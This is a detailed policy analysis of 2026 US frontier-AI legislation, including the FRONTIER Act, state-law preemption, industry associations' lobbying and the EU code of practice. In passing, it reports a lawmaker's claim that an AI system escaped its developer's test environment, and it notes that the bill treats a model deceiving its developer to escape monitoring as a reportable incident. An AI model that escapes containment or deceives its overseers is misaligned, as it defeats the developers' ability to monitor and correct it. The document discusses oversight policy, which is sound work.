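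None of these steps creates a government review before release. A developer could publish its report on launch day, and CAISI could not delay the launch. The maximum fine for most violations is $1 million a day. Over a year, that would equal 73 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but less than 1 per cent for one with $50 billion.

#### What would have happened to state laws

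Under the draft, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud, and could still regulate how people deploy and use AI.

A document from Trahan's office listed some of the laws the draft would affect, Roll Call reported. They included a California law that makes developers summarise their training data and part of another on watermarks. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* also concludes that the wording could displace those three. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reports that the draft would displace the training-data law. But it says the draft would not override the Illinois law, which is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' account.

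The preemption would expire after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The federal duties would expire at the same time. Since developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits, those duties might operate for only two years. The deadline would force Congress to reconsider the bargain, but it would give states very little time to prepare if Congress failed to act.

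#### How the associations responded

On June 4, BSA (2026) called the draft "credible and substantive." It praised the stronger role for CAISI and the renewal of a law on sharing security information. It said it wanted to discuss the provisions on model definitions, thresholds, audits and reporting with the sponsors, but did not mention preemption.

The draft counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training toward the 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it does not clearly explain what happens when one company fine-tunes another's model. Suppose a software company with $2 billion in revenue adapts a large open-weight model for accountants. It could become a large frontier developer and need two audits a year if the original model's training counts toward its total, but it would probably have no obligations if only its own computing counts. Many BSA members adapt other companies' models,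 so the definition of a large frontier developer could matter more to them than the content of the audits.

TechNet's president, Linda Moore, said the draft should advance a "long-overdue conversation" about national rules and help avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation". She accepted the need for safeguards, transparency and accountability but took no position on who should carry out audits or how often.

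NetChoice was the most critical of the three. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, told the Washington Examiner that the "aggressive auditing regime" and the data-sharing requirements could put companies' trade secrets at risk. The draft would partly protect those secrets by letting developers impose confidentiality rules on their auditors and by exempting audit reports from freedom of information requests. But auditors would still see unredacted material, and a developer might reasonably worry that an auditor's employee could later join a competitor.

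| Provision | BSA | TechNet | NetChoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and thresholds | Wanted to give input | No specific comment | No specific comment |
| Audits | Wanted to give input | Supported accountability in general | Objected |
| Reporting and data sharing | Wanted to give input | Supported transparency in general | Objected |
| Preemption | Did not mention it | Supported national rules | No comment in the Examiner's report |

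Later that month, SIIA called for a formal federal framework. The call was compatible with the draft but was not an endorsement of any of its clauses. ACT had asked for a single federal law in its response to the June order. Small developers would have benefited from the draft's revenue thresholds as well as from preemption.

BSA welcomed the federal Obernolte-Trahan draft a year after signing a letter against the RAISE Act, although both required safety work before release. The RAISE bill of May 2025 could have prohibited a release, which the federal draft could not do, so BSA could take both positions without changing its view on who should decide when a model is ready.

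### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party introduced a revised bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. It keeps the core of the draft's rules for frontier developers but drops its provisions on subjects such as education and the workforce. In his office's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promised "clear rules of the road". Representative Erin Houchin, another sponsor, pointed out that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's test environment that week.

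The table compares the draft with the bill, using the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office.

| Provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue | All frontier developers |
| Published safety framework | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
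| Outside checks | Licensed auditor twice a year | Annual compliance audit |
| Extra checks for the largest developers | None | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Power to stop a model | None | Temporary emergency orders |
| State laws affected | Laws specifically regulating model development | Duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |

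The spending test should reassure most software companies. The accounting company in the earlier example would have to spend $1 billion on AI in three years before it needed a published framework or an audit. However, the bill might still make it a frontier developer, which would have to produce model reports. Because of the revenue test, a research company that had raised and spent $3 billion but earned only $20 million would escape the audits, even if it had the most dangerous model in the country.

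The FRONTIER Act also defines a reportable incident more narrowly than the draft did. The draft included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which could have covered every successful jailbreak. The Act removes that category and adds actual harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Developers would file fewer trivial reports, but officials might not hear of a jailbreak like the one behind the June 2026 restrictions unless the developer judged that it created a catastrophic risk.

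#### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Officials would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The developer could demand a rapid hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

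Anthropic had none of these protections when Commerce sent its export control letter on June 12. The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is close to the formal process that SIIA's Paul Lekas had requested. The bill's main weakness is that officials could claim to be acting for another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign military intelligence, which is the kind of reason Commerce gave in its June letter.

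The emergency power is a mixed result for the associations because it gives companies predictability but is also the first power in either federal text that could stop a release. Developers that disliked the informal pressure of 2026 might accept this exchange, but those that never faced that pressure might see no benefit.

#### Responses to the bill

TechNet welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" but did not endorse the bill. Moore's strongest praise was for the June draft, which she called "a constructive starting point". She supported a federal framework for evaluating national security risks but did not comment on the licensed auditors, the emergency orders or the narrower preemption.

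The most enthusiastic responses came from researchers, think tanks and AI safety groups. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". *What They're Saying*, which Lori Trahan's office published within a week, quotes about a dozen such supporters and no industry association. Politicians choose whom they quote, and some associations may still have been consulting their members. Even so, the revision was better for safety groups than the draft. It added an emergency power and narrowed preemption, which left industry with less protection from state laws.

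Supporters disagreed about whether the government could carry out the bill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that private auditors have more capacity and expertise than the government, which would only set standards and intervene in emergencies. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors, write the rules and receive the reports, but the bill creates the post in a single line among its definitions. Several sets of rules would be due within 180 days. CAISI's experience in 2026 suggests that an office with important duties and few protections can lose its influence quickly.

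The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported later that month that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The broader Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft when its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act.

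### Protection for sharing security information

Almost every part of industry supported the June draft's provision to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 until 2035. The act has the same initials as CISA, the cybersecurity agency, but is separate from it.

A company that discovers an attack often has information that could protect others, such as the address the attacker used or the flaw that let the attacker in. Its lawyers may advise it to stay silent because customers could sue over their private data, competitors that exchange information could face an antitrust case, and a regulator could use the report against the company. The 2015 act reduces these risks for companies that share threat information for security purposes and first remove unrelated personal data. It does not require anyone to share, and it does not excuse poor security.

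Flynn told the Senate in June that the June order depends on such sharing, and asked for a long-term renewal of the act before it expired on September 30. The act is most relevant to the order after testing. If a trusted partner uses a new model to find a flaw in banking software, the act makes it safer for the partner to warn the banks and the government. It may give less protection to a developer that reports what its model can do in general, because a capability is not necessarily a threat or a vulnerability under the act.

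Congress extended the cyber information-sharing law only briefly, to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible for the law, insisted that any long renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Some opposition also came from members who distrusted the cybersecurity agency.

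On November 2, business groups began another campaign for Congress to add a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law to the annual defence bill, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the coalition had 35 industry groups and included banks and utilities. By then the standoff had lasted more than a year, because one committee chairman had held up the renewal despite broad support from industry associations.

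### The case against displacing state laws

More than 100 organisations, including unions, consumer groups and children's advocates, asked congressional leaders on June 18 to reject the Great American AI Act. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) calls the bill's ban on state regulation "the heart of this proposal". The signatories supported some of the bill's other provisions, such as funding for worker training, but said Congress could pass those separately.

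The signatories' best argument is that development and deployment are hard to separate. The draft let states regulate deployment, but a company often has to change how it trains a model to change how the model behaves. If a state prohibited chatbots from helping users build biological weapons, a developer could argue that the law really regulated training. As an example, the signatories cited a California child safety bill whose critics had said that compliance would force companies to modify their training.

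Companies might not need to win such cases. The signatories expected that a state attorney general with a small budget would hesitate to start years of litigation against some of the world's richest companies. This fear is plausible, although the draft's exceptions would give states a strong defence in many cases. Some of the signatories' other examples are weaker. For instance, they listed state laws requiring self-driving vehicles to obey traffic rules, but these laws apply when a vehicle is on the road, and the draft expressly protected rules on activities after deployment.

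They also argued that the draft "would not require a single company to actually make its product safe". For frontier models, the same is largely true of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. The draft would have added outside audits to disclosure rules much like California's, so it was stronger than the two state laws on this subject. The trade looks much worse on other subjects, because the draft would have displaced California's law on training data without creating an equivalent federal duty and, for three years, would have stopped states from responding to new problems in model development.

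Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project made this last point when she told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, also opposed preemption, calling it a "non-starter".

#### The reply about conflicting duties

The associations mainly reply that developers cannot sensibly follow 50 different sets of rules. A model has the same weights in every state, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for the whole country, including people who cannot vote there. Each new law also brings its own definitions, deadlines and forms.

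"Conflicting" is too strong a word for the frontier laws that exist so far. California's deadline for reporting most incidents is 15 days and New York's is 72 hours, so a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. The laws would conflict if one state required a disclosure that another prohibited. The signatories said that states had deliberately harmonised their laws, and New York's decision to rewrite the RAISE Act on California's model supports that claim. The associations have a better argument about future laws, since states considering them may not copy California.

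The FRONTIER Act partly resolves this disagreement. It displaces state duties only in three areas where it creates federal ones, and it protects state laws on children and on the use of AI. But Trahan's office says both that the ban covers "new" obligations and that it is aimed at the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. The sponsors would need to clarify whether it applies to those laws. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill, also wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. That would avoid a gap while officials wrote the rules and licensed auditors, and would add little burden for developers that already comply with the state laws.

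### Amodei's proposal and the new Congress

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going much further than either House text. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

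The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop training too, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Its auditors would mostly examine how a company manages risk, and their reports would not decide whether a model could be trained or released. Amodei's waiting period also addresses a developer's ability to use an unreleased model to accelerate its own research, which most arguments over release leave out.

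Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that Anthropic wants rules it can afford and its competitors cannot. Anthropic already does much of the testing, and a waiting period for everyone would preserve its lead over American rivals, though not over foreign rivals that were exempt. How fair the charge is would depend on the plan's details. A threshold covering only the few largest developers would burden newcomers much less than one covering any company that trains a large model.

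No association took a prominent public position on Amodei's plan in the first days after its publication. Associations with frontier developers among their members would find agreement difficult. NetChoice had already objected to the milder audits in the June draft, and ACT opposed mandatory review altogether. BSA might accept outside testing if the duties fell on the original developer, but a power to block training could delay the models its members build products on.

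The midterm elections made some form of binding law more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects the new Congress to put AI at the top of its agenda, hold hearings and issue subpoenas. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that strong legislation was now much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature.

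Democratic committee leaders can refuse to consider a bill that preempts state laws unless it includes oversight they find strong enough. They cannot easily pass oversight alone, because Trump's officials have sought preemption and he could veto a bill without it. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. The associations therefore still have bargaining power, but in exchange for preemption they will probably have to accept more than the disclosure rules and audits they were discussing in June.

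The FRONTIER Act has an equal number of sponsors from each party, which gives it an advantage as a starting point. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will expire, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

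## How much the associations have influenced policy

An association has influenced a policy if officials would have acted differently without the association. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so any estimate has to rely on when officials changed a text, whom they had heard from by then, and what reasons they gave. For the June order and the August framework, most of this information is secret or comes from unnamed sources.

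### Why a match between request and result proves little

On June 1, 2026, BSA published its call to give cyber defenders first access to new models. The next day, Trump signed an order that provided for early access by trusted partners. BSA's post could not have been the source of that provision, because the leaked May draft already contained it. Anthropic had also been giving selected defenders access to Mythos Preview since April. BSA may have raised the idea privately before the draft existed.

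Officials may also have already wanted what the associations asked for. Flynn asked the Senate in June 2026 to strengthen CAISI, but Trump had already directed CAISI in his July 2025 AI Action Plan to lead assessments of models' national security risks, according to Claims Journal (2026). Somebody with better access may also be making the same request. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Politico the company would press Trump to hand evaluations to CAISI. If Trump had agreed, ITI and SIIA could have claimed a success that belonged mainly to OpenAI.

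An association that loses a vote may also have influenced policy by preventing a stricter bill. Whether an outcome counts as a victory depends on the starting point. The June order increased the government's role compared with January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty. The headline *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reflects that comparison. But the order was a relief for the industry compared with the drug-style approval Hassett had talked about a month earlier.

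Four kinds of evidence would make a stronger case:

- **Dated drafts** show what changed and between which days. They can rule out a request that arrived after the change.
- **Meeting records** show who had the opportunity to persuade officials, though not whether they succeeded.
- **Testimony from officials** can explain why they changed something, but they may prefer to credit public comments over a donor's phone call.
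- **Shared wording** can link a submission to a text, unless both copied an older document.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 public comments with the changes that agencies made to more than 30 proposed federal rules. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their effect grew as businesses supplied a larger share of the comments. This method can't be used on the August framework, which has no published proposal, comments or final text.

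*Copy, Paste, Legislate*, a 2019 investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, used software to compare state bills with model bills written by interest groups. It found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills over eight years, of which more than 2,100 became law. The copying still leaves some doubt about whether the interest groups influenced policy, because a legislator who already supports a policy may copy a model bill only to save time.

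### What the associations asked for and what happened

In the table, "weak" means the result matches a request but other explanations fit at least as well. "Moderate" would require suitable timing and a published change in the text. "Strong" would also require a record or an official's account linking the change to an association.

| Request | Result by early December 2026 | Evidence that associations caused it |
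|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | Granted in the June order, although officials also restricted models by other means | Weak: the May draft was already voluntary, and Sacks and other officials opposed licensing |
| CAISI in charge | Not granted: the NSA sets the threshold, and CAISI lost much of its independence | None: the request failed |
| Narrow scope | Mostly granted: the order covers models with advanced cyber capabilities, and the framework reportedly only closed ones | Weak: the May draft had the same cyber focus, and companies campaigned separately for open weights |
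| Confidentiality | Granted in principle, with unpublished terms | Weak: the May draft already required protections, which also suit the government |
| A formal, published process | Partly granted: a process exists, but the framework is secret | Weak for the process, which the June order already required; none for publication |
| Early access for defenders | Granted in the order and in developers' own programmes | Weak: the May draft and the developers' programmes came before BSA's first public proposal |
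| Preemption | Not granted: Congress has passed no law displacing state AI laws | None for the result; associations may have helped keep the idea alive |

Not every association made every request, and none of the eleven publicly joined the campaign to release the framework.

The leaked draft already included the requests that the June order granted. If associations influenced those provisions, they did so before May 21, in conversations with no public record. Business Roundtable gave thanks for being consulted, which suggests that some of these conversations took place. The main change after May 21 shortened a 90-day period to 30 days, a subject that none of the five associations mentioned in its public response.

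The White House also supported preemption, which *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) lists among the legislative priorities sent to Congress on March 20. On the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI published a blueprint that asked for both a stronger CAISI and federal rules in place of state ones (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Congress still did not act, although the associations, the president and one of the largest AI developers all wanted preemption.

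New York's RAISE Act offers better evidence of influence. In a May 2025 letter, BSA, CCIA, NetChoice and others objected to the bill's pre-release duties, and the December rewrite removed its ban on releasing dangerous models. Both versions are public, and the change went in the direction the associations wanted. The evidence is moderate rather than strong because individual companies also opposed the bill and California had just passed a milder law that New York could copy.

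### The calls before the cancelled signing

Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks spoke to Trump shortly before he cancelled the May 21 signing. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that they had persuaded the White House to call it off. Its sources said the three men succeeded by appealing to officials who wanted faster AI development, including some in the vice president's office and at Hassett's National Economic Council.

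Sacks's role is the best documented. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Sacks had attended official briefings on the order earlier that week and indicated that he would not oppose it. He then called Trump and warned that voluntary vetting would become a de facto licensing regime, and the event was cancelled within hours. This sequence is stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between an association's statement and the final text. ACT made a similar argument about de facto gatekeeping, but its statement responded to the signed order, so it can't explain the earlier cancellation.

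There are at least two rival explanations. One source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", in which case the callers reminded him of a view he already held. The administration was also divided. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) cites a Politico report of three camps among senior staff. Without settled advice, Trump may have been easier to persuade by phone.

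These explanations can all be partly true. Trump's dislike of regulation does not explain why he planned to sign the order on May 21 and stopped that morning. The calls explain that more easily, but not why he signed a nearly identical order 12 days later. The callers failed if they wanted to kill the order, but the final text did shorten the review, which may have been their aim. A separate Axios report on the signed order cited a source who credited Sacks with the 30-day period.

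The companies also disagreed among themselves. Kahn reported that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the May draft, with its review of up to 90 days. Some of the industry's leaders defeated a draft that two of the leading developers had accepted, and an association with members on both sides would have struggled to take part.

#### The regulator and the accord

Company leaders intervened again in September. Demis Hassabis of Google had proposed an industry-funded regulator, modelled partly on the body that oversees American brokers. Abdullahi (2026), in *Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang Reportedly Urged Trump to Reject AI Regulator*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang each spoke to Trump against the proposal. They worried that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would dominate the regulator, and Trump did not go ahead with it. As in May, Trump also had his own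 doubts about regulation, so the meetings may not have been decisive.

The clearest case is the accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces it to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch where the executives agreed on the text. Semafor had three sources for this account and Politico had five, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the wording.

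The result suited a company that preferred light oversight. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the accord includes internal and external reviews, but Stan reports that it has no penalties or timeline. No association can show close to this much influence over the year's other documents. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord.

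A chief executive can agree to a one-page pledge over a weekend, while an association has to consult its members first. That speed matters when dealing with a White House where the president can change his mind quickly. Associations' staff and patience are more useful in Congress, or in an agency that has to publish a rule and answer comments, where speed matters less.

### The labs' edits to the August framework

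The three largest closed-model developers also had a direct opportunity to change the framework. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July. Political Wire's *White House Silent on Public Release of Its AI Framework* (2026) seems to contradict this, quoting a Semafor report that the same companies had "yet to see details" before the meeting on August 4. Both reports could be correct if the companies had seen an earlier draft but not the finished version.

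Others got access later, when it was probably worth less. Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that Microsoft and several smaller companies attended the August 4 meeting. By then officials said the framework was complete. A company can suggest a different definition when it comments on a draft, but at a briefing it mostly learns what others have decided. However, 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), written for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reported that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

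The reported contents do not show which party obtained which terms. Nolan reported a request for nearly launch-ready models, which would help both developers and testers. Developers would not have to hand over early versions, and testers would not have to evaluate a model that was about to change. The limits on employees' access to a model under review look like a burden that no developer would request.

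The decision to leave out open-weight models pleased some companies and worried others, and it may not last. The day after the meeting, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were considering including them. If they do, the companies behind the July open-weights statement will have won only a temporary exemption.

Comparing the July draft, the three companies' edits and the final framework would settle much of this. Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which helped run the process. The evidence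 so far shows that the three companies had privileged access, but not that they weakened the framework.

### Regulatory capture and what research has found

Critics often describe such access as regulatory capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) defines capture as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's intent and action. To show capture under this definition, a critic has to identify the public interest, show that policy departed from it more than once, and show that the industry caused the departure. A meeting with a company does not establish any of these by itself.

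The economist George Stigler had set out a stronger theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally obtain regulation and that it mainly benefits them, for instance by keeping out new competitors. Sacks's complaint about Amodei's plan follows this theory, as does smaller developers' fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Lobbying against any regulation is a different kind of capture, because companies gain from the absence of a rule. The two kinds can lead companies to take opposite positions, as they did when Hassabis proposed a regulator and Zuckerberg opposed it.

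#### Interviews about AI policy

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture in American AI policy. They counted the interviews in which experts identified each channel of influence.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
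| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, such as through research funding | 10 |
| Information management, or controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Agenda-setting ranked above direct advocacy, which suggests that comparing what the associations requested with what they got may miss the most important influence. For example, the June order's threshold covers hacking but not biological weapons or a model's tendency to act without instructions. If companies had helped officials to see model risk mainly as a cybersecurity problem, they would have influenced the order before anyone drafted it. But Mythos had just found thousands of software flaws, which is enough to explain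 why officials concentrated on hacking.

The study measures the perceptions of seventeen experts, too few to show how often each channel works. Experts who follow AI policy closely may also notice industry's successes more than its failures. The counts are most useful for identifying channels to investigate.

In the theoretical paper *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?* (2025), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh argued that large technology companies influence how people define a problem, which solutions seem available and when politicians are ready to act, because the companies own the technology under discussion. Anthropic's role in 2026 fits that description. The company built the model that alarmed officials, supplied most of the early information about it and designed the first scheme for sharing it. The theory explains why one developer could matter more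 than eleven associations, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the difference.

#### Ninety-eight lobbying campaigns

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the best general evidence about lobbying, gives a less dramatic picture. Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki and colleagues randomly selected lobbyists from federal disclosure reports and asked which issue they had worked on most recently, which gave a sample of 98 issues, including obscure ones. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for up to four years, between 1999 and 2002.

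On about 60 per cent of the issues, policy did not change. Lobbyists who defended the existing policy therefore had a large advantage over those who wanted to change it. Money was a poor predictor of who won, partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side. When policy did change, it usually changed substantially.

Associations' record on AI testing follows this pattern closely. Voluntary testing was already the policy before the June order, and it remained so afterward. A statute for CAISI and preemption of state laws would both have been new, and neither had passed by early December. An association that did nothing might have ended the year with a similar record. The study's findings also make it risky to infer much about influence from the associations' budgets, or from the larger sums that Meta and other companies spent.

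The comparison is limited because the researchers studied issues in Congress and the agencies, where change needs agreement from many people, while the June order needed only one signature. Most of the 98 issues also drew little public attention, whereas AI was a subject of national debate by the spring of 2026.

Public opinion did not decide the result either. Kahn cites a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters from May, in which 79 per cent supported government testing before release and 87 per cent supported a power to block models that threaten national security. Trump introduced only voluntary testing, and his order ruled out the blocking power. A theory of capture would predict this gap between opinion and policy. However, the institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and voters may support an idea in a poll without caring much about it. The poll also does not show how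 voters would weigh a delay against losing ground to China, which Trump gave as his reason.

### A comparison with Europe's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act of 2024. Independent experts led the work and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, associations, academics and civil society groups. The code is useful for judging the associations' influence because the experts published successive drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before releasing the final text on July 10, 2025.

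The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them. Its introductory text refers to "internal or independent external testing", which would let a developer do the testing itself. The code's first draft went further and asked for independent expert testing before a model's release. By the third draft, signatories had to obtain outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before putting a model on the market, unless the model was sufficiently safe.

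In March 2025, CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of CCIA, objected that the third draft of the code still included burdensome external risk assessments and that its transparency duties would threaten trade secrets. The argument had some legal basis, since a voluntary guide to a law should not quietly add to it. But the Act does not define an adequate evaluation, and a code that let each developer judge its own work would have added little.

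The final code kept the requirement. Outside evaluators must test a model in addition to the developer's own staff, with two exceptions:

1. The developer can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
2. The developer searches early for qualified evaluators and cannot appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

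The wording did narrow, from outside assessments of risk to outside evaluations of the model. An evaluator can measure how well a model writes malicious code without judging whether the developer should release the model. The second exception could also matter in practice, because few organisations have the skills to test a frontier model. But CCIA Europe did not get what it wanted, and it still called the burden on developers disproportionate when the final text appeared.

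Published drafts show that lobbying did not remove external testing from the code, but they are less clear about who narrowed it. Developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised in *Coded for privileged access* (2025). Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the Trump administration had also pressed the European Commission over the code. The narrower wording could therefore reflect pressure from several parties.

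Developers also had leverage because they could refuse to sign, as Meta did. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the external evaluation rule. Most leading American developers therefore accepted a duty in Europe that NetChoice resisted when a similar one appeared in the June draft of the Great American AI Act. NetChoice's position may reflect the interests of members that would face audits for the first time, or it may be a starting point for negotiation.

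The European process took about eight months from the first draft to the last, far longer than the 60 days the June order allowed. An American agency facing a new model capable of hacking might not be able to wait that long. But the August framework was meant to last beyond one emergency, and publishing a draft for two weeks would have shown whether smaller developers' complaints led to any changes.

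### Expertise and its costs

Officials often need what associations know. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, wording and political information that a small staff cannot produce. On this view, an association changes policy by helping an ally do more, without changing anyone's mind. Such help could be valuable because CAISI has a staff of only about 30 and the rules in the FRONTIER Act are unfinished.

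Some of the industry's contributions to the testing debate were useful regardless of who benefited. Its question about sharing models with allied testers exposed a gap in the May draft, and combining duplicate vulnerability reports, as BSA requested, would help volunteers who have no lobbyist. An association can also collect such problems from dozens of companies and remove the names, so members can admit difficulties they would hide from a regulator.

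The danger is that an association chooses which facts to present, and officials with few experts of their own may not notice what it leaves out. An association has no reason to volunteer that a proposed threshold would miss a member's model, or that a member could easily afford an audit. This can happen without dishonesty. If every technical adviser works for a company that wants a quick release, officials will hear many good arguments against delay and few about what testers could find with another month.

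Expertise also does not settle questions of value. Engineers at a frontier developer may know better than anyone how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack, but they have no special authority on how much of that risk the public should accept in return for an earlier release. When the associations opposed pre-release precautions in New York, they were making a judgement about who should bear a risk, and officials had no reason to defer to them on it.

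Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for research, and stronger transparency and ethics rules. More expertise in government would let officials check what associations tell them, and ITI and SIIA have themselves requested it for CAISI. Transparency would be cheaper. An agency could publish each submission on a draft, list its meetings and explain in a sentence why it accepted or rejected each major change, while withholding trade secrets and classified thresholds. Associations that bring sound technical advice would lose little, since they already publish much of what they ask for. Company leaders who call the president would find it harder to disclose their calls, and no current proposal for the August framework would require them to.
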